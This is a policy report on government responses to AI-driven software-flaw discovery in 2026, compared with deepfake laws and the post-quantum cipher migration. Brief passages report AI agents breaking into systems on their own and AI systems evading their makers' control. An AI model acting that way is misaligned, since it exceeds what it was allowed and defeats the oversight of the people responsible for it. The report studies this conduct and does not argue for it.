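Officials met the August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the text to a selected group of companies and had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether a participating developer may share a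 model with another government.

The government has not published a total for the models it has reviewed under the framework. It is publicly known to have changed the availability of three models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6), all before the framework was finished. Counting CAISI's separate tests would not give this total, because a test under a CAISI agreement is not a designation by the NSA.

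The number of reviews, their average length and the number of flaws fixed during them are not public, which makes it harder for governments to learn from Mythos. Publishing these figures would let people judge whether 30 days is too short or too long without revealing anything about the classified tests.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

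Mark Zuckerberg, one of the people who had spoken with Trump before the May order collapsed, helped shape this agreement. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about the agreement at a White House state dinner the week before. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force adopted its charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It therefore cannot punish a company that fails to report.

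The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Semafor broke the news that evening, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes its description of official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". The White House then published the commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

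- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording about the board meeting is even weaker, since the companies only "aim" to hold one.

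The accord also deals mainly with a different danger from the one that Mythos Preview raised in April. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes an AI agent breaking into a system on its own, as several had done that summer. Internal controls on a model's alignment may do little to stop a criminal who deliberately uses the model to find flaws.

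### Was it licensing?

Supporters of the American approach say it is quick and leaves room to adjust. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the administration's accord with industry balances innovation with regulation.

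The legal position supports the case for a voluntary framework. In a Lawfare interview, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting of models before release. A mandatory system would need legislation from Congress, and the EU's experience suggests that such a law can take three years, while a voluntary framework took 116 days. Officials can also revise a benchmark without a vote, which is useful when models outgrow tests as quickly as they did in 2026.

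That flexibility works in both directions, because a president can drop an executive order as easily as sign one, as Trump did with Biden's.

Some critics think the scheme is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, welcomed the order but asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said of the September accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

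Others think the June order is already too strong. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, called the order a licensing regime in practice. It complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Adam Thierer called the scheme's voluntary character a "continuing fiction". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can also extract concessions unrelated to security, such as limits on speech.

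The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, makes this argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It treats the June export controls as an implicit threat behind every later "voluntary" request. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that a president can now decide in secret who gets a powerful model first. In theory, he could give his own party early access before an election and deny it to the opposing party.

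Most of this disagreement seems to come from the difference between the order's text and its use. Sanders is right that a developer can legally ignore the early-access framework, but within a month of the signing, two developers changed who could use their models, one under a legal order and one after a request. The Fable 5 case was closer to a product recall than a licence, because the model was already on the market. The GPT-5.6 case looks more like licensing, but it is a single example from before the framework existed. Without the framework's text or any record of later reviews, it is hard to tell whether these cases reflect temporary early problems or how the process normally works.

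There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model on them. There is much less reason to hide the rules about how long a review lasts, what counts as passing or how to appeal. The Atlantic Council makes a similar distinction and argues that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". Hiding the rules also gives large developers an advantage, intended or not, because they have seen rules that small competitors have to guess.

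An Atlantic Council proposal would have CAISI lead testing and let the Commerce Department restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days, but it would have weakened the government's bargaining position. The requirement for a written finding would probably have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested the finding. The proposal also warns that companies may stop sharing test results if those results can lead to a ban, so the start of a review would not depend on what companies volunteer.

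Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, would have been outside the American framework however strict it was. In November, three months after the framework was ready, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests. Early access can give defenders a head start, but the length of that head start depends partly on companies that have no reason to take part.

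### Britain, its allies and the EU

The British government issued an open letter on April 15, eight days after the announcement and nearly three weeks before the new American testing agreements. Its AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview that month and published the results. Britain could move quickly because it already had an institute with staff, cyber ranges and access to the model. On June 22, it issued a joint statement with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

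Companies do not have to act on an open letter or a joint statement urging them to take a threat seriously, so neither ends the policy lag under Liu's rule.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on November 30, almost eight months after Mythos. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, but disclosure and independent checks would also help against hacking.

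Burnham wants international principles agreed before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. Agreeing the principles first could keep British law from conflicting with other countries' laws, but it makes the timetable depend on other governments. If the bill waits for a compact that Britain will negotiate during 2027, it may not become law until 2028.

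The EU already had a law, so its position was almost the reverse of Britain's. On May 7, a month after the announcement, its negotiators reached the provisional deal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties that cover models like Mythos stayed on schedule, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin on August 2, one day after American officials finished their framework. The EU and American systems overlap a good deal, since both involve assessing a model's hacking ability before it is widely available. But the EU's duties are public and compulsory. Legislators had set the August date in 2024 and did not bring it forward in response to Mythos.

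### Which steps were new

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release dated from 2024, and the May 2026 announcement extended the practice to three more companies. The June order moved the centre of this work from a standards office to the NSA and set a secret threshold for it.

Trump's June order only partly returns to Biden's, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls it a "full circle." Biden's order required every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to report its test results. Trump's asks developers to hand over the model itself, which gives the government a closer look, but they can refuse.

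The order's instructions to federal agencies and its section on prosecutions mostly put existing powers to more urgent use. The clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners were more original, although Anthropic had already chosen its own partners for Mythos Preview. The order gave the government a role in a process that the company had started alone.

The export controls were the sharpest break with past practice. The Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, but the Atlantic Council notes that such controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. These controls took an entire commercial AI service offline. They were also the only American step in the table that a company could not legally decline. The department imposed them without published criteria, seven weeks before there was a framework for handling such cases.

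## Two comparisons: sexual deepfakes and quantum code-breaking

Whether governments reacted slowly to Mythos depends partly on how quickly they usually react to new technologies. Two other cases give some idea of how much that speed varies. Sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made images or videos showing a real person naked or in a sexual act, appeared publicly in 2017, and the EU's ban on the tools that make them began to apply in December 2026. Quantum computers able to break today's encryption do not exist yet, but the US government has been looking for replacement ciphers since 2016.

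### Nine years of sexual deepfakes

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. On December 11, the technology site Motherboard reported on the videos and warned that anyone with some programming skill could make them. By early February 2018, a free app let people make them without programming, and Reddit had banned the forum where people shared them. Legislators did not need a forecast, because the tool, its users and its first victims were already public.

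Some people in Washington noticed quickly. Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, but it did not advance. When the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, it worried mostly about elections and national security. That autumn, the detection company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic, and that all the people in those were women. Deeptrace had a product to sell and could not count what people shared privately, but neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between what Congress was discussing and what people were making. A year later, Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, found a bot on Telegram that had produced fake nude images of more than 100,000 women.

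In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that showed their biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudifier", a tool that undresses people in photos. For some of the rest, the images may have been removed or may never have existed.

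President Trump signed the first US federal law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, on May 19, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz had introduced it in June 2024, after a classmate of a 14-year-old girl in Texas made and shared fake nude images of her. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

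The table shows how many years several laws lagged behind the Motherboard article. It also gives the lag from Deeptrace's study, for readers who think one news story is too little evidence.

| Measure | In effect | Years since December 2017 | Years since October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia makes sharing sexual deepfakes a crime | July 2019 | 1.6 | Earlier than the study |
| England and Wales do the same | January 2024 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
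| Take It Down Act, criminal part | May 2025 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Take It Down Act, removal within 48 hours | May 2026 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| EU ban on the tools | December 2026 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

Virginia outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes in 19 months by adding fake images to an existing law against sharing real ones. So the long delays elsewhere were not inevitable, although a state could do much less than Congress or the EU about websites run from abroad.

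### The Grok images and the EU ban

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on nudifiers. Around the end of that year, users of X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress women in photos other people had posted. It did so publicly and on a huge scale, and some of the images appeared to show children. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, and the Commission opened one on January 26. In March, the Council and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

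The timing suggests that Grok prompted the legislators to act, but it probably also mattered that they had a suitable bill in front of them. The EU had already taken a slower route with a 2024 directive that requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027. The Omnibus let legislators go from a negotiating position to a ban in force in about nine months. About eight years had already passed before either institution put a ban on the tools into a negotiating text, and officials are very unlikely to have needed that long to notice the problem.

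The EU's original approach to AI depended only on a system's intended purpose, but the final wording of the ban also covers foreseeable results. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider is liable if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if its design makes them reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not added adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", according to the law firm Cooley, and providers must correct misuse that people report. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the images.

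The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), almost nine years after the Motherboard article. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but a small operator outside Europe may not expect to pay.

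One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission had already sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop such tools from spreading. But some governments were not ready. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) also points out that outsiders cannot verify what safeguards the sites have. Even a willing regulator may therefore need time to prove a violation.

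Shultz and colleagues had warned in October that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties applied only to the largest platforms. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, because a site that ignores a fine still needs someone to process its payments.

### Replacing ciphers before anyone can break them

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets software check that an update came from its maker. Most of it relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody had such a machine then, and nobody has publicly shown one since.

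In 2016, NIST, the US standards agency, called for quantum-resistant replacements (Moody, 2023, *NIST PQC The Road Ahead*). Cryptographers submitted designs and spent years attacking each other's. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the process between April 2018 and September 2025. In 2022, researchers broke two promising candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, on ordinary computers, before either had become a standard. In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures.

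The standards were early only in the sense that they came before a quantum computer that could break these ciphers. Counting from Shor's proof, which was very good evidence that such a computer would break them, the standards took 30 years, far longer than any deepfake law. So to judge whether a government acted in time, we need to know both the policy lag and how long the government had to act.

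### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple test for this. It uses three lengths of time:

- x is how long the data must stay secret.
- y is how long it takes to move every system to new ciphers.
- z is how long until someone has a machine that breaks the old ones.

If x + y > z, it is already too late to wait.

The value of x matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the cipher. The old cipher therefore has to protect each message for x years after it is sent, even if everyone has switched to a better cipher by then.

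Suppose a foreign ministry needs its messages to stay secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its ciphers, and expects a code-breaking machine in 15 years. Since 10 + 8 is 18, the ministry fails the test by 3 years. A message sent in year 6, for example, should stay secret until year 16, a year after the machine is expected. Messages sent with the old cipher are at risk from year 5 (z − x), and the ministry will use that cipher until year 8 (y). It will therefore expose three years of messages even if it starts replacing its ciphers today, and five years of messages if it waits two years to start.

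Digital signatures are less urgent because x is close to zero for most of them. Nobody can use a machine built in 2035 to forge a software update in 2026. Some signatures have to resist forgery for much longer, for instance when equipment that will run for twenty years has the means of checking them built in.

### The lead-time rule

The weak point of the test is z, because nobody knows when the machine will be built. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, dealt with this by estimating a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048, a very widely used cipher, by 2026, and an even chance by 2031.

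This suggests a rule that works for other capabilities too. Let L be the lead time of a protective measure, from decision to full effect, and let A(p) be the number of years within which the capability will arrive with probability p. Then begin once

L ≥ A(p)

For encryption, L is x + y, because protection is complete only when the last secret sent under the old cipher no longer needs to be kept. The latest safe starting date is A(p) − L years from now.

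In 2015, Mosca's estimates gave A(1/7) = 11 years and A(1/2) = 16 years. An organisation that needed 10 years to migrate and had no long-lived secrets had to start by 2016 if it accepted a one-in-seven risk of being late, but could wait until 2021 if it accepted an even chance. If its data also had to stay secret for 10 years, L was 20 years, and it should already have started at either level of risk.

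Choosing p is a policy decision. A low value makes sense when being late would be far worse than being early, but it means that the capability will often not have arrived by the date policymakers prepared for. As of early December 2026, no publicly known quantum computer has broken RSA-2048, which is consistent with Mosca's estimate that it would probably not happen by now.

By Mosca's figures, the American effort was too late. The 2022 goal that Moody quotes was to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035, four years after Mosca's even-odds date. Messages that had to stay secret for ten years would have needed a new cipher by 2021, three years before NIST had a finished standard. Someone who expects the machine in 2045 would consider the same timetable early enough.

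The rule also helps governments choose between measures. When the British NCSC warned in May 2025 about AI that finds software flaws, its forecast ran to 2027, which left at most about two and a half years. That was probably too short for a statute as slow as the EU's AI Act, but long enough for a voluntary framework like the American one. A government can also shorten L, for example by drafting legal powers before it needs them.

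### What an AI model found in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results that one of its internal Claude models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about lattices seem hard even for quantum computers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on those problems being hard. Both use structured lattices, whose extra patterns make the schemes faster and their keys smaller but also give an attacker something to exploit.

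The most important paper describes a quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives its running time as roughly

n^(O(log n))

where n measures the size of each structured piece and the number of pieces stays fixed. Cryptographers had believed that the work needed to break such systems grew much faster with n. To see the difference, ignore all constants and compare n^(log₂ n) with 2^n. At n = 256 they are 2^64 and 2^256. At n = 512 they are 2^81 and 2^512. Doubling n multiplies the attacker's work by an enormous factor in the second case, but by only about 130,000 in the first.

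The constants protect the standards for now. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks still need fewer operations, and those are hopeless in practice too. Both standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more pieces, so the new result does not directly describe how their security grows. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten a real system. It counted the results on unstructured lattices as evidence that ciphers built on those lattices are secure.

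Three days after the papers came out, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It asked organisations to move faster to the new ciphers, and said that it and cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections now that AI provides better analytic tools.

CIRG still supports moving quickly to the new ciphers, even though they have just become a little more doubtful, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids, which combine two ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

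The early standards held up well against this surprise, partly because their designers had left a large safety margin. But the episode also exposed a weakness in the two main standards, which both depend on lattice mathematics. SLH-DSA is a finished alternative for signatures that does not use lattices. For agreeing on keys, NIST chose a non-lattice backup, HQC, in March 2025, but it is still unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). If the attack had been practical, organisations that had already switched would have had no official replacement ready. CIRG wants NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

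In a separate warning that same week, on December 2, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that US agencies cited discoveries by American AI companies that affect some cryptography already in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected this warning to the lattice papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that the agencies meant other weaknesses, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". We cannot judge how serious these other weaknesses are from NIST's confidence about the lattice papers.

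### How far the migration has got

Ordinary users' messaging and browsing have made the most progress, mostly without the users knowing it. The Signal messaging app began using a quantum-resistant method in 2023, and the main browsers now have one too. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it saw used post-quantum key agreement. A few companies made this change by updating their own software, which is much easier than replacing ciphers in power stations, bank networks or satellites.

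The US government is mostly still planning. President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of June 22, 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets the main deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2027 | NIST finishes a pilot migration on some of its own systems |
| December 31, 2030 | The most sensitive civilian federal systems use new ciphers to agree on keys |
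| December 31, 2030 | Federal contractors comply, under a rule that officials still have to propose and finalise |
| December 31, 2031 | The same federal systems use new digital signatures |

The order's 2030 deadline applies only to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", although Otto describes the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The order leaves national security systems to the NSA, which requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from January 1, 2027. The budget office's instructions, issued two days after the order, set out five phases running to 2035 and gave agencies until October 2026 to submit a plan, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026).

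Many organisations do not know where they use the old ciphers. Ten years after NIST called for replacements, the first of the NSA's six steps is to take an inventory, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). The order gives officials until March 2027 to describe what a machine-readable list of a product's ciphers should contain. NIST's draft timetable, in slides by Regenscheid (2026), would discourage the old algorithms after 2030 and forbid them only after 2035.

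Other targets are similar. Australia aims to finish by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Google aims to finish by 2029. Governments foresaw the problem and produced a technical solution, but most of the implementation lag is still ahead.

### Why one response began so much earlier

| | Sexual deepfakes | Quantum code-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | Almost entirely women, many of them private individuals | Potentially everyone, including governments, armies and banks |
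| Who owned the problem | Police, platforms and legislators each had a part | NIST for standards, the NSA for national security systems |
| Technical standard | None that would stop the images | Published in 2024 |
| How certain the threat was | Certain, because it was already happening | Near certain in principle, very uncertain in timing |
| When the main response began | Years after the harm | Before any machine could do harm |

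The row on certainty is the most surprising. If governments had been waiting for proof, they would have acted on deepfakes first. By 2019 there were victims, videos and a count, while the date of a code-breaking quantum computer was and still is a guess. Uncertainty about the future therefore does not fully explain why policy comes late.

Having an agency clearly responsible for the problem seems more important. NIST had written the old cryptographic standards, so replacing them was clearly its job, and it could begin without a new law. No agency had a comparable duty to stop sexual deepfakes. Work on a new standard was also useful while officials were still unsure when a quantum computer could break the old ones, because a better cipher is worth having even if that never happens. Few people object to a better cipher on principle, whereas a ban on sexual deepfakes has to define consent, protect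 lawful speech and reach websites in other countries.

Who was at risk probably mattered too. Governments were protecting their own secrets from quantum computers, whereas the early victims of deepfakes had to persuade other people to act. The Take It Down Act began with one girl whose case reached a senator. But Virginia acted within 19 months to protect the same kind of victim, without a technical standard, so neither the victims' position nor the lack of a standard made delay inevitable.

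The two cases differ on almost every row, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. They are also extreme examples, and a fairer test would include threats that governments prepared for but that never came. The quantum case is not a proven success either. Preparation will have been too slow if a code-breaking quantum computer arrives in 2029, and some of the current hurry will look wasteful if it arrives in 2060.

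AI that finds software flaws falls between the two. Powerful institutions were among the likely victims, and security agencies already existed to help them, so policymakers had some of the advantages they had in the quantum case. But NIST could offer everyone one set of ciphers, while every software flaw needs its own patch, often from a volunteer or a company that no security agency controls.

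## Why rules arrive late

As the quantum and deepfake cases suggest, uncertainty about the future explains only part of policy lag. Most of the other causes are ordinary features of how states collect information, settle arguments and hire staff. These causes lengthen different parts of the lag, so fixing one may do nothing for the rest. For example, a government with excellent testers can still spend three years on a bill.

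### Recognition: what officials can see

Developers know more about their models than officials do, because they run the first tests and decide what to publish. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) adds that nobody has a full view of the chain of companies that build, adapt and use a model, so it is often unclear who could best reduce a given risk. METR's judgement in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend rested partly on private information from Anthropic, so an official without the same access could not have checked it. A legal duty to report test results narrows this gap, but the US dropped its reporting requirement in January 2025.

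Governments can also test models themselves if they are willing to pay for it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts the budget of CAISI, the US testing centre, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre, which recently added "Super Intelligence" to its name and became CAISSI, has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement, a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

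By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports. ABC News reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The much larger National Security Agency now tests models too, but its benchmark is classified, so Congress, the states and hospital security teams can learn little from it.

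Recognition is also slow because legislators tend to describe existing products, as the European Commission did in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Once a subject looks covered, officials have less reason to check whether the wording fits the newest systems. *How long does it take for a government to respond*, a dataset of 90 AI safety failures from Failure First, a small independent project, includes four cases in which a general framework existed before anyone documented the specific attack. In each case, the framework covered hostile attacks in broad terms but did not anticipate the one that occurred.

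Even deliberately open wording can leave a law hard to apply to new technology. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Yet courts still struggle to apply it to AI, according to *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025).

### Decision: why agreement takes so long

A rule on AI may impose large costs on a handful of companies and bring small benefits to millions of people. The companies have good reason to organise, and most of the public does not. Dickinson's warning that large firms influence the rules rests on this old argument from political economy. The argument also implies delay, because a well-organised group often finds it easier to block a rule than to write one.

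Trump reportedly spoke with three men before he cancelled the May signing, none of whom ran a hospital or a water utility. But the cancellation delayed the signing by only twelve days, though it also eliminated most of the review period. The likely victims of AI hacking included banks and software makers, which are also well organised. That may be why this cause did less damage here than it did with deepfakes.

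Officials also worry about blame. Dickinson gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where everyone can see the mistake if the agency approves a harmful drug, but nobody can count the patients who would have lived if it delays a good one. The agency therefore has an incentive to approve drugs slowly. AI models need no such approval, so the same fear can make officials slow to restrict them, because a company leaving the country is easier to see than an attack that a restriction prevented. *Regulatory lags for new technology* calls the wait for permission "regulatory delay" and the wait for a rule "regulatory lag", and says software mostly faces regulatory lag.

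Public attention is scarce, and a crisis can capture it. Political scientists call such a crisis a focusing event. In his 1980s account of agenda-setting, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy tends to change when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood come together. A crisis gets the problem recognised and often makes the political mood favourable, but someone must have the proposal ready.

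The decision lag can be short after an accident. After the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a presidential commission reported that October, and sweeping regulatory change came in less than a year, according to Failure First. The Grok images similarly sped up the EU's ban on nudifiers, because legislators were already considering a suitable bill.

Policymakers respond more slowly to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Mythos Preview was unusual because a company's announcement prompted a quick response without a disaster. Reacting to crises can also lead policymakers to focus on the latest one. The voluntary accord of September 2026 followed alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, and it does little about criminals who use AI to hack.

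Disagreement among experts gives hesitant legislators a defensible reason to wait. In a mid-2024 survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 81 percent of the European specialists who answered thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. They agreed much less about whether the AI Act would stay relevant. When asked whether its method of sorting uses of AI by risk would prove future-proof, they gave answers at every point from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with 43 percent in the middle. One panellist remarked that the Act took years to draft and many people still thought it rushed and premature.

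The disagreement extends to AI progress itself. Xavier describes scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that range from a plateau to faster progress by 2030. The OECD thinks current evidence cannot rule out any of them. But this uncertainty is a weaker excuse for delay on software flaws than on AI in general, because by August 2025 the British NCSC and a senior DARPA official had both said publicly that AI was changing that field.

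Competition between states lengthens the decision lag because the country that acts first puts its own companies under a rule that their foreign rivals do not face, while other countries share the benefit of safer software. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Digital Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act, as a response to growing geopolitical competition. Only about 9 percent of their respondents thought governments were likely to severely restrict larger models in the next few years.

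The fear of driving companies away may be exaggerated, though. Only 19 percent of the same respondents thought the EU's rules were likely to hinder innovation and push companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because only two people from industry answered that round.

Some governments delay on purpose. In 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed an AI bill that had looked nearly certain to become law, according to *Back to the future*, a blog post by the law firm Constangy. Virginia had been among the fastest to act on deepfakes, so a state can act quickly on one AI problem and decline to act on another.

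US states passed more than 200 technology laws in 2024 while Congress passed very few, according to *State lawmakers pass more than 200 tech policy laws in 2024*, from NYU's Center on Technology Policy. The centre's director partly credited the unusually large number of states where one party controlled the government. Congress had many proposals to consider, and Dickinson cites a count of over 150 AI bills in its 2023–2024 session. The states and Congress faced the same technology, so its speed cannot explain why the states passed more laws. The number of state laws does not show whether they were any good.

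### Implementation: after the vote

A law may require a system to be secure without saying how to test for it. Engineers then have to turn the requirement into technical standards, and companies can reasonably ask for the standards before they have to comply. This process delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties by up to 16 months.

Dickinson and Frazier would formalize this kind of wait with a "sunrise clause", which keeps a law from taking effect until a condition is met, such as the agency being able to judge what companies send it. They warn that audits and disclosures produce only paperwork if nobody in government has the expertise to evaluate them. By their reasoning, part of the implementation lag is useful if somebody uses the time to build that expertise.

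Staffing is another cause of delay. In the European panel, 84 percent rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important or very important for keeping the AI Act up to date, a higher share than for any other factor Ojanen and colleagues listed. One respondent wanted "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise".

Courts can lengthen the implementation lag even before anyone sues. Dickinson describes how US agencies, expecting a legal challenge, add analysis and let their lawyers strike out parts of a draft, and how some eventually avoid making formal rules at all. Legal scholars call this ossification and have debated how serious it is.

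After a law takes effect, judges may disagree for years about what it means. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop sophisticated criminals from breaking into government computers, and ten years later extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Employers then began using it against workers who broke office computer policies, and appeals courts split over whether the Act allowed this. The Supreme Court settled the question in 2021, 35 years after the Act passed, ruling six to three that people who misuse information they are entitled to see do not violate the Act.

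### What can grow in 39 months

*Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The AI Act, for example, took about 39 months to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Over that period, cyber time horizons would grow about 29-fold (4.9 doublings) at AISI's slower estimate of an 8-month doubling time, and about 315-fold (8.3 doublings) at its faster estimate of 4.7 months.

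The AI Act was slow even for the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that laws agreed at first reading, as the Act was, took 17 months on average in the 2019–2024 term, while those that needed a second reading took 39 months. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in about eight months, under pressure from duties that were about to start.
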